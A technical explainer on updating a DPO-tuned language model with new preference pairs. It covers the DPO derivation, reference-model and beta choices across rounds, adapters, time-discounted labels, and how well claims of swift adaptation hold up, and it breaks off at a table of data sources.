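# Updating a preference-tuned language model on new preference data, and how to test claims of swift adaptation

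## How preference tuning works, and three meanings of "without retraining"

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). After that, they train it on comparisons, in which people, or another model used in their place, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use comparisons partly because most people can tell which of two summaries is better more easily than they can write a good one.

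The older way to learn from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, with the same goal but fewer parts.

Preferences can change after a model's release. A company revises its house style, or users complain about a habit that the original labellers liked. Whoever maintains the model must then update it on a batch of new comparisons. A common claim is that DPO makes this quick because it works "without retraining". That phrase can mean at least three things, only one of which follows from how DPO works.

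### From a pair of answers to a probability

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). In an example from Microsoft's (2026) guide to its fine-tuning service, the prompt asks for the capital of France, the chosen answer is "The capital of France is Paris", and the rejected answer is "I think it's London". The pair doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is, or why. Because the rejected answer is both wrong and hedged, a model trained on many pairs like this one could learn to avoid "I think" as well as factual errors.

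To train on such marks, both RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers the first answer depends on the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

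Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. DPO relies on the fact that only the difference matters, so adding the same number to both scores changes nothing.

### The two stages of RLHF

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022 as the canonical recipe: supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Only the last two steps use preferences.

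First, developers fit the reward model, a separate network that scores any answer. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that produces one number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen answers further above rejected ones.

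Then comes the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives each answer a probability. The policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The full objective has a penalty in it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

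Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that normally comes from the SFT stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and beta controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those in its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty will find bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

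### How DPO joins the two stages

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective and asks which policy would be the best possible one, if the scores were known. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. Dividing the objective by beta and flipping its sign turns the problem into minimising the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

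This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The denominator does not sum to 1 over all answers, so it needs a normalising constant $Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt but not on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

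In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer and multiply it by a factor that grows with the score. Nobody can compute this directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else:

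$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The implicit reward, $h_\theta(y)$, is beta times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on that answer, not how probable the answer is. In the Paris example, the policy equals the reference model at the start of training, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted preference is 50%, even if the model already assigns Paris a thousand times the probability of London. If training then raises the log-probability of the Paris answer by 2 and lowers that of the London answer by 3, the margin with beta at 0.1 is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The predicted preference rises to 62%, and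 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.47.

Each pair changes the weights in proportion to how badly the implicit reward orders it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. If the log-probability of the Paris answer had fallen by 1 and that of the London answer by 6, the margin and the loss would have been the same. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows that in real runs the gap can widen while the chosen answer becomes less likely.

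DPO needs less computation than RLHF. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains, it has no reward-model stage, does not generate answers during training (usually the slow part), and does not need the extra value model that PPO trains to estimate future reward. Lambert lists several recent open models whose developers used DPO or a close variant, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 (all 2025), but considers it a way to get a good model rather than the best one. Laboratories with enough engineers mostly use other methods that can produce better models.

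### What "no retraining" can mean

A claim that DPO spares its users retraining may concern any of these:

- **No reward model to refit.** The new pairs go straight into training the policy.
- **No return to the earlier model.** The new round starts from the already tuned policy and uses only or mainly the new pairs, which is sequential DPO. The alternative is retraining from scratch: going back to the model as it was before preference tuning and training on old and new pairs together.
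- **No change of weights.** The model behaves differently although nobody has trained anything.

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but this saves somewhat less work than it sounds, because the policy now holds the information that a reward model would. Rafailov and colleagues chose the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", which implies that when preferences change, the language model is itself an out-of-date reward model. An RLHF team has to update two networks and a DPO team only one, but the DPO team still has to do a training run.

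The derivation does not settle whether a team can skip the return to the earlier model. The loss allows a developer to start from an already tuned policy, but the formula for the best policy applies to one set of pairs, one reference model and one value of beta. If the set contains only new pairs, the formula describes the best policy for those pairs. The old pairs then influence the result only through whatever the starting weights and, depending on which model serves as the reference, the penalty preserve of them. The team has to measure how much of that influence remains. An RLHF team can take the same shortcut by continuing from its current policy and reward model. Lambert describes present-day post-training as many rounds of new answers and new scores, in which DPO, PPO and simpler filtering methods are alternatives for the same step.

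For the new pairs, a team also has to decide which model's answers to compare, a question that did not come up in the first round. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes the answers that people compare. After a round of tuning, the policy writes somewhat different answers. Answers by the model now in training are on-policy data, and answers by an older version or another model are off-policy. Lambert reports that including some on-policy answers helps DPO act on the wording the model would produce. A team that only relabels its old answers may therefore be correcting sentences its model no longer writes.

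DPO changes a model's behaviour by updating weights through gradient descent, so new preference pairs have no effect without a training run. LoRA adapters cause some confusion here because the model's own weights stay fixed while developers train a small set of added weights. This reduces the memory needed for training and makes the result easy to store and swap, but it still requires preference pairs, a training run and a check of the result. Techniques that leave every weight unchanged, such as putting an instruction in the prompt, work however developers tuned the model, so they are not an advantage of DPO.

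### Where the claim of swift adaptation comes from

Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight", by which they mean, on the last point, that it needs no sampling from the model during fine-tuning and little hyperparameter tuning. They tested it on film-review sentiment, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters and a fixed set of preference pairs for each task. GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Their one remark about speed is that DPO reached its best dialogue performance "relatively quickly", which refers to training steps within a single run. They did not test a second round of training or a change in people's preferences, and they mention neither in their limitations.

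One experiment in the paper tested generalisation, though it looks a little like adaptation. Rafailov and colleagues took the policies they had trained on Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles. With both policies always picking the most probable next word, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. The preferences and the weights were unchanged, so the result doesn't show how fast a model learns from new labels. *Is DPO Always the Better Choice for Preference Tuning LLMs?*, an explainer from Deci, a company that sold language models, describes the same comparison as one of "adaptability", with DPO ahead. This may be one way a finding about news articles became a belief about updates, though it is hard to be sure.

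The same explainer contains about the clearest version of the claim. Deci argues that a reward model needs continuous updates to reflect evolving human preferences, and that DPO "bypasses this requirement entirely". This overstates the point. DPO leaves no reward model to refit, but the policy itself then has to be updated as preferences change.

Other sources make more careful claims about speed on the same basis. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the online *RLHF Book*, credits methods like DPO with letting developers iterate rapidly on training data and other settings. This describes how quickly developers can repeat experiments, and it would be true even if every run started again from the SFT model. Microsoft, announcing DPO for the GPT-4.1 models, called it "computationally lighter and faster than RLHF" because it does not require fitting a reward model. Both statements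 are reasonable, but neither is about how quickly a tuned model can adapt to new preferences. Stronger claims about such adaptation appear mainly in explainers.

Researchers who study changing preferences tend to describe DPO as poorly suited to handling them. *Online DPO* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the words "swift adaptation" for something that continual learning demands, and it promises "rapid adaptation" from its own variant, which trains two LoRA adapters at different speeds and lets them compete. It says that ordinary DPO "does not adapt well to online preference data streams", and that training it on one domain after another leads to forgetting. This criticism calls for some caution because the paper proposes a replacement, but others agree with it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) says that static DPO models often fail to capture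 preferences that evolve. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) objects that current preference-tuning algorithms ignore when a label was given, and it adds a discount to the loss so that recent pairs weigh more.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as simple and efficient, and credits online reinforcement learning, such as PPO, with the ability to adapt continuously through real-time feedback. This overstates PPO's adaptability. The policy does generate new answers throughout training, but a reward model scores them, and unless someone updates that model, its scores still reflect the old preference pairs it was trained on. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *D2PO*, between generating new answers during training and collecting new preferences.

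Singhal and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of how fast reward models and DPO models learn from new preference pairs. They took models of both kinds that had trained on the same initial data, trained them on 5 or 50 new pairs, and measured what share of 250 held-out pairs each ranked correctly. They used implicit reward to get the DPO models' rankings. After 50 new pairs, the DPO models' accuracy rose from 56% to 56.5% on one task and did not change on the other two. The reward models' accuracy rose from 60% to 62%, from 43% to 57%, and from 48% to 56%.

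Singhal and colleagues call this initial evidence, "though not conclusive", which seems right. The models had 125 million parameters, and the tasks were artificial, such as packing as many different nouns as possible into 50 tokens. With 250 test pairs, a shift of two points is within the noise. The jump from 43% to 57%, which appeared within five pairs, is also what one would see if a single crude rule had flipped its sign. And the test measured ranking, whereas a team updating a deployed model cares about what the model writes. Still, the test directly compares how quickly the two methods adapt, and DPO was slower.

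## Running another round of DPO on new pairs

A second round of DPO uses the same loss as the first, but the starting point and the reference model can now each be either the original model or the last checkpoint. The original model is the model before any preference tuning, usually the SFT model, and the last checkpoint is the tuned model now in use. Whoever runs the update also has to choose beta, a learning rate, the number of passes over the new pairs, and whether to train all the weights or a LoRA adapter. The reference model is the setting most likely to be wrong without anyone noticing, because training software sets it by default and the right choice depends on whether the new pairs extend the old preferences or overturn them.

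### The starting checkpoint

A team that has only new pairs should normally start from the last checkpoint, because it already has the behaviour that round one taught and the new pairs mostly won't teach it again. The sequential DPO experiments in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) resume each stage from the previous stage's adapter, because practical pipelines tend to work that way. Starting from the original model makes sense if the team still has the old pairs and wants to retrain on everything, or if it wants to discard what round one taught.

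Loading the original model by accident is easy to catch by scoring the starting model on held-out pairs from round one before training. If it is the original model, the score will be the same as it was before round one.

The main argument against always continuing from the previous checkpoint is that small tendencies can build up over many rounds. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used one round of DPO to give a model a trait such as superstitious optimism about luck. They then ran further rounds in which the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the initial one, to imitate users who keep preferring the newest version. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength out of 100. When each round started from the previous checkpoint, the luck trait grew or held steady in most configurations, and some runs ended at an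 extreme. When each round started from the initial model, the trait grew in only one configuration, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset per round, and it stopped growing after the second round.

Roe and colleagues used each round's starting checkpoint as that round's reference model. Their comparison therefore changes the starting point and the reference together, so it can't show which one causes the growth. The algebra in the next part gives some reason to suspect the reference. Their labels are also more extreme than real ones, since actual users would presumably stop preferring the newest model at some point, as Roe and colleagues concede.

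In a representative DPO run, the average sentence length had collapsed by the fourth round, but the judge's coherence score fell only a little. A team that runs many rounds should therefore track crude statistics like sentence length as well as a judge's scores.

### The reference model

According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source training library, the software uses the model as it was at the start of the run as the reference unless the user supplies another one. In a second round, the default reference is therefore the model produced by the first round. In Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to a commercial training service, the reference is "typically the pre-DPO checkpoint", which in a second round could mean either the model before any DPO or the model produced by the first round.

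The difference follows from the formula for the best policy. Write $\pi_0$ for the original model, $r_1$ for the reward implied by the old pairs and $r_2$ for the reward implied by the new ones. Round one, at full convergence, gives

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_1(x,y)/\beta}$$

If round two uses $\pi_1$ as its reference, the formula applies again on top of the first result:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r_2(x,y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y))/\beta}$$

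The new reward adds to the old one when round two uses the tuned model as its reference. If the reference is $\pi_0$ instead, the result is $\pi_0\, e^{r_2/\beta}$, which no longer includes $r_1$. The new pairs alone then define the target, even if training started from the tuned weights. The loss doesn't directly constrain the model on prompts unlike any in the new pairs, so its behaviour there depends on the starting weights and on what generalises from those pairs.

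**A worked example.** Take one prompt with two possible answers, A and B, which the original model gives with equal probability. In round one, 80% of the labels favour A. In round two, people have changed their minds and 80% favour B. With only two answers, the formula reduces to a sum of log-odds:

$$\log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\text{share favouring } A}{\text{share favouring } B}$$

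A share of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the log of 4 is 1.386. With beta at 1, round one raises the log-odds from 0 to 1.386, so the model answers A 80% of the time. Round two lowers the log-odds by 1.386 from the reference model's value, which takes them from 1.386 to 0 if the reference is the last checkpoint, or from 0 to −1.386 if it is the original model. With beta at 0.1, every shift is ten times as large, and a shift of 13.86 from 0 gives odds of about a million to one.

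| Log-odds of A, and chance of A | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| After round one | 1.386 (80%) | 13.86 (99.9999%) |
| After round two, last checkpoint as reference | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| After round two, original model as reference | −1.386 (20%) | −13.86 (0.0001%) |

With the usual beta of 0.1 and the default reference, a complete reversal of opinion produces a model that answers B half the time. If the original model is the reference, the same labels produce a model that practically always answers B. Real runs stop well short of full convergence and involve many prompts at once, so they probably won't match these exact numbers, but the direction of the difference should hold.

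The coin flip can be right. If the two batches are equally good samples of what people want, half of all labels favour each answer, and retraining from scratch on both batches would also give 50/50. But adding rewards gives the same result as pooling labels only in special cases. Suppose 80% favour A in both rounds. Pooling leaves the model at 80%. With the last checkpoint as reference and beta at 1, the second round raises the log-odds to 2.77, so the model answers A 94% of the time, and a third such round takes it to 98%. This matches the growth Roe and colleagues saw, and it can happen even if opinion never became more extreme.

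In the reversed example, the training logs for both runs end with a loss of 0.50 and an implicit reward that predicts an 80% preference for B, but only one of the two models actually favours B when it writes. The metrics match because they compare each policy with its own run's reference, and both policies have moved 1.386 towards B relative to those references. To tell the models apart, a team has to look at their raw probabilities or sample some answers. For a similar reason, Bhandari and colleagues trained each stage against the previous adapter but scored every checkpoint against the untouched base model, which put all the margins on one scale.

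The choice of reference model also affects the size of the first gradients, through the weight that DPO gives each pair. For a reversed pair, where B is now chosen and A rejected, that weight is $\sigma(h(A) - h(B))$. If the last checkpoint is the reference, both implicit rewards start at zero and the weight is 0.5. If the original model is the reference and beta is 1, A's implicit reward starts 1.386 above B's and the weight is 0.8.

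The 20% of new labels that still favour A get a weight of 0.5 with the last checkpoint as reference and 0.2 with the original. The net push towards B is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 in the second. With the last checkpoint as reference, the run initially weights every pair equally, including those the model already orders correctly, whereas with the original it gives more weight to pairs that contradict what the model learned before. The choice of reference is therefore likely to change how many training steps the model needs to adapt.

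These starting values also show which reference a run is using. If the reference is the starting checkpoint, the first logged loss is 0.69 and the average margin is zero. In the example with the original model as reference, the first loss is 1.33.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports the most direct comparison between updating the reference model after each round and keeping it fixed. It describes three rounds of a DPO variant on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that solves math problems with a code interpreter. Each pair has one solution with a correct final answer and one with a wrong answer. The starting model solved 77.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 46.1% of those in the harder MATH set. Moving the reference to the latest model after each round raised these scores to 83.9% and 51.2%. Keeping the reference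 at the SFT model raised them to 79.9% and 48.0%, less than half the gain on each set.

That is a large gap, but all three rounds rewarded the same thing, and the labels came from an answer key. Letting rewards add up across rounds is desirable when the target stays the same and the labels are reliable. The paper suggests that the moving reference did well because the reward is more accurate in mathematics than in general chat. It also says that the fixed reference should better preserve abilities outside the training domain.

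*sDPO* (2024) also supports the moving reference, again with unchanged preferences. In a preliminary test on 7-billion-parameter models, a reference that had already gone through preference tuning gave better results than the plain SFT model or a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model. The method therefore splits one dataset into steps and uses the model from each step as the next reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues against the moving reference on the grounds that, if noisy labels have made the policy worse, the next round takes that error as its baseline and later rounds can amplify it, so the choice of beta is only part of the problem.

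The last checkpoint seems to be the better reference when the new pairs extend the old ones or agree with them, and the original model seems better when the new pairs are meant to replace the old ones. Many real batches do some of each. In that case, it is reasonable to use the original model as the reference and mix in the old pairs that still hold, so that the target includes them. A team that has only a downloaded, already tuned model may not have the original. When the SFT model was missing, Rafailov and colleagues trained a stand-in by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, but in a second round such a stand-in would already lean towards the new preferences.

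### Moving the reference during a run

The reference model can also change within a single round. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) call this trust-region DPO, or TR-DPO, in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. The hard version copies the policy's weights into the reference after a fixed number of steps. The soft version blends them in at every step, in a proportion called alpha.

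TR-DPO is meant to reduce overoptimisation, in which a model's answers get worse as it moves far from the reference. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and the lost probability can go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. The loss surface also flattens as the margin grows, which makes overoptimisation hard to reverse. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets the margin to zero and each pair's weight to 0.5. In a small artificial problem, plain DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the data, and both versions of TR-DPO reduced this shift.

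Some of the results on language models are good. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of rated answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 18.2% with plain DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. The gain was much smaller when they started from the version of Llama 3 that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. That model's win rate rose from 40.3% with plain DPO to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard updates.

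Results were more mixed for the older Pythia models. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO's answers with plain DPO's on 500 test prompts per task. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried several settings on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. TR-DPO won 47.4% of comparisons and lost 42.0% with a hard update every 512 steps, but won 30.4% and lost 59.6% with one every 64 steps. With soft updates and alpha at 0.8, it lost 75.4%. At 6.9 billion parameters, the soft version with alpha at 0.6 lost to plain DPO on both summaries and dialogue, and at 12 billion both the soft and hard versions lost slightly on summaries.

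A reference that follows the policy too closely stops restraining it, which probably explains the heavy losses. But the Llama 3 results came from alpha at 0.8 and a hard update every 32 steps, close to the settings that did worst on Pythia. So the right speed depends on the model and the data, and a team has to find it by trial. Gorbatovski and colleagues also kept the preferences unchanged. TR-DPO is a way to get more out of one dataset, and there is no direct evidence that it helps when preferences change. In the A/B example, each reset adds the new reward again, so a long enough run would eventually overturn the old preference. But it would also exaggerate every new preference that didn't conflict with an old one.

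### Beta

When a second round uses the last checkpoint as its reference, beta also sets how much weight the new labels get relative to the old ones, because the two rewards combine as $r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2$. In the A/B example, halving beta to 0.5 for round two doubles the downward shift to 2.77 and produces 20/80, the same result as switching to the original reference. However, it also doubles the shift on every other new pair.

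Thinking Machines and Hugging Face both suggest 0.1 as a starting value for beta. *Building Math Agents* tested three values over three rounds with a moving reference. On GSM8K, the final accuracy was 81.7% with beta at 0.01, 83.9% at 0.1 and 82.8% at 0.5. The lowest value produced the largest gain in the first round but then lost its advantage, apparently because the model's answers had become too similar to make useful new pairs. A beta tuned on a single round may therefore be too low for several rounds.

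If beta is too low, the margins grow quickly while the answers become repetitive or strange. If it is too high, the implicit reward ranks the new pairs correctly but the model's answers hardly change. The second failure is easier to overlook because the ranking accuracy in the log is high.

### Learning rate and number of passes

Preference tuning uses lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines recommends between 1e-5 and 1e-6, and Hugging Face's default is 1e-6 with three passes over the data. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* reports a lower rate, 4e-7 or 2e-7 depending on the model, and at most one pass. In its experiments, the best version usually came between steps 150 and 600, based on tests every 50 steps. At 32 pairs per step, that is roughly 5,000 to 19,000 pairs.

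Many updates will have far fewer pairs. A thousand new pairs make only 31 steps at that batch size, so a small set may need several passes to change the model at all, but repeated passes make memorisation more likely. No setting avoids this trade-off. A team can hold out some of the new pairs, test often, and keep the checkpoint from just before the held-out score starts to fall.

When the last checkpoint is the reference and the learning rate is too low, the loss stays near 0.69 and the margin stays near zero. When the learning rate is too high, accuracy on the training pairs approaches 100% while accuracy on held-out pairs stalls or falls, and the log-probability of the chosen answers often drops steeply.

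Some drop in the probability of the chosen answers is normal with DPO. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a larger drop on GSM8K when the run started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers. The paper's remedy is to add a second term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer. Hugging Face's library supports this as a weighted combination of the DPO and SFT losses. It seems worth trying when the log-probability of the chosen answers keeps falling and samples from the model look unlike either answer in the pairs.

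### All the weights or an adapter

A LoRA adapter is a sensible first choice for a small set of new pairs, because the team can remove it if the update goes badly. It needs a higher learning rate than full training, about 1e-5 in Hugging Face's manual, because training updates only the added weights. Someone who switches from full training to an adapter and leaves the rate at 1e-6 may see almost no change and blame the data.

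Things get more complicated when round one also lives in an adapter, because the software then needs the round-one model twice, once to train and once as a frozen reference. The manual for an older version of the library, 0.7.10, lists three ways to arrange this:

- Load two full copies of the model, each with the round-one adapter. This works but wastes memory.
- Merge the round-one adapter into the base model and train a new adapter on top. Switching the new adapter off then gives the reference. If the first adapter was trained on a compressed (quantised) model, a careless merge costs 1–2% in performance.
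- Load the round-one adapter twice under different names, train one and freeze the other. The only extra cost is the memory for one small adapter.

In that version, if the user named no reference, the trainer computed the reference probabilities by switching the adapter off. Hugging Face intended this for the second arrangement. With an unmerged round-one adapter, switching it off would have made the original model the reference, whereas according to the current manual the reference is the model as it was at the start of the run. Two teams could therefore run nearly the same script on different versions and train towards the two different targets in the A/B table. A team can tell which target it has from the first logged margin. The library's option for moving the reference, as TR-DPO does, is also unavailable for adapter training that keeps no separate reference model.

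Another option is to train a separate adapter for each batch. Qi and colleagues train an adapter for each domain, keep a random sample of each domain's pairs, and then search for the weighted sum of the adapters that does best on the combined samples. This suits batches that cover different topics much better than a batch that reverses earlier preferences, because a weighted sum of two opposite adapters tends towards a compromise.

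### New topics, new qualities and reversed preferences

New pairs can differ from old ones in three ways, and the choice of reference depends on which it is.

Some batches cover **new topics**, as when a company whose assistant answered questions about software starts to offer help with tax returns. The old and new pairs then share hardly any prompts, so the two rewards apply to different questions and adding them is harmless in principle. Other batches reward a **new quality** on familiar prompts, such as coherence in a model that earlier pairs taught to give more detail. The team usually wants both rewards here too, so the last checkpoint is the natural reference, although the two qualities may compete within a single answer. In a batch of **reversed preferences**, people reject what they used to choose. The team wants to remove the old reward, and adding the new reward to it leaves the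 model with a coin flip between the two answers.

Bhandari and colleagues studied the first two cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One of their four settings pairs helpfulness with harmlessness, using datasets that share less than 1% of their prompts and contain no flipped labels. Another pairs verbosity with coherence. They found the gradients of the new and old pairs nearly at right angles in every setting where they measured them. Training on the second objective sometimes strengthened the first and sometimes weakened it, but the weakening apparently didn't come from direct conflict between the new and old pairs.

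A true reversal, in which the same two answers swap places, should look different. The direction of the gradient for that pair flips exactly, so training on the new data does work against training on the old. How much an earlier preference fades in Bhandari and colleagues' settings is therefore a poor guide to how fast a reversed preference will fade.

A team can quickly check whether a new batch extends or reverses round one by ranking the responses in each pair with the last checkpoint's implicit reward, measured against the original model. If the ranking agrees with most of the new labels, the batch mainly repeats or extends round one. If it agrees with far fewer than half, the batch may reverse it. This check isn't conclusive. After training on harmlessness alone, the model in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment agreed with only 38% of the helpfulness labels, although no label had flipped.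 Someone should also read a sample of the pairs and check any prompts that appear in both batches.

### Discounting old labels

If a team knows which old labels are out of date, it can delete or relabel them and retrain. Often it knows only that opinion has shifted over the period in which it collected the data. For this case Son and colleagues developed non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which multiplies each pair's loss by a factor that shrinks with the label's age:

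$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_{c,i}) - h_\theta(y_{r,i})\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the label, $T$ is the present, and gamma is a number between 0 and 1. When gamma is 0.95, as in most of the experiments with language models, a label loses half its weight about every 14 time steps. As gamma approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

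NS-DPO retrains from scratch with the SFT model as a fixed reference, so it needs the old data and a date for every label. Son and colleagues did not test it as a low-compute second round on an already tuned model.

No public dataset records a clean change in preferences, so they simulated one. One experiment spread 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the pairs before a change point, and a second, which often disagreed with the first, labelled those after it. The test used only the second model's preferences. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the training pairs carry new labels, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old preference. With gamma at 0.95, those pairs hold about 65% of the total weight, enough to outweigh the older pairs.

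NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 50% even when every label had flipped, while ordinary DPO failed. The accuracy gap reached about 20 percentage points when the change was both large and recent. The two methods did about equally well when no more than 70% of the labels differed, and NS-DPO did no worse than ordinary DPO when nothing had changed.

Son and colleagues also simulated gradual drift by blending survey answers from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, while ordinary DPO scored about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend by itself made no real difference.

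A simpler alternative is a sliding window, which drops every pair older than some cutoff. In a small synthetic test, it reached about the same final accuracy as NS-DPO but took more training steps, presumably because it discards old pairs that still carry information. In the same test, NS-DPO's final accuracy hardly changed for gamma between 0.5 and 0.9, though lower values needed longer training.

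Both the evidence and the method have limits. As in Singhal and colleagues' test, the accuracy measures how the model ranks responses, not what it writes. All the language-model runs used Llama-2-7B with LoRA. For one of the three datasets, Son and colleagues computed gamma from the known date of the change, which a real team may not know. The discount also reduces the weight of all old labels, including those that are still right. If a safety rule appeared only in early pairs, the model would gradually lose the evidence for it.

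Their theoretical result suggests that drift increases the number of preference pairs needed, even when the method handles it well. For a simplified class of policies, the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, compared with the square root in standard results without drift. Taken at face value, these rates mean that halving the bound takes sixteen times as many pairs instead of four.

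In their survey, Liu and colleagues give NS-DPO as the answer to preference drift, and there appears to be little follow-up work on dated labels. The nearest successor is DZ-TiDPO, from *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), which also builds decay over time into preference tuning. It deals with changes within one conversation, such as when a user contradicts an earlier request and the model should follow the later statement. It does not address how to weigh last year's labels against this month's.

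## Getting pairs that can teach the current model

Even with the right reference model and beta, an update can fail because of the answers in its pairs. Suppose a company wants its assistant to stop opening every reply with an apology, and it buys new pairs with answers from a different model that never apologises. The labels may all be correct, but no pair contains an apology, so the loss doesn't train the assistant to drop the habit.

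Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a formula for this. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the share of the chosen answers that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ its share of the rejected answers. If chosen and rejected answers come from independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

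With beta at 1, an answer four times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones gets four times its old weight, and an answer equally common in both keeps its weight. An answer that appears in neither has no ratio, so the formula doesn't determine its probability.

Pan and colleagues also prove, for an idealised case, that a training step does not change the probability of an answer that no pair could contain. This can't hold exactly in a real network, because the same weights determine the probabilities of all answers, and those probabilities must sum to 1. The probabilities of answers outside the pairs do change, but only as a side effect of what the model learns from other answers, and nobody has labelled those outside the pairs.

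### Sources of new pairs, and the delay each one brings

| Source | Who wrote the answers | What the team waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Other models, often older ones | A download and some filtering |
| Logged user choices | The deployed model | Enough users to reveal a preference |
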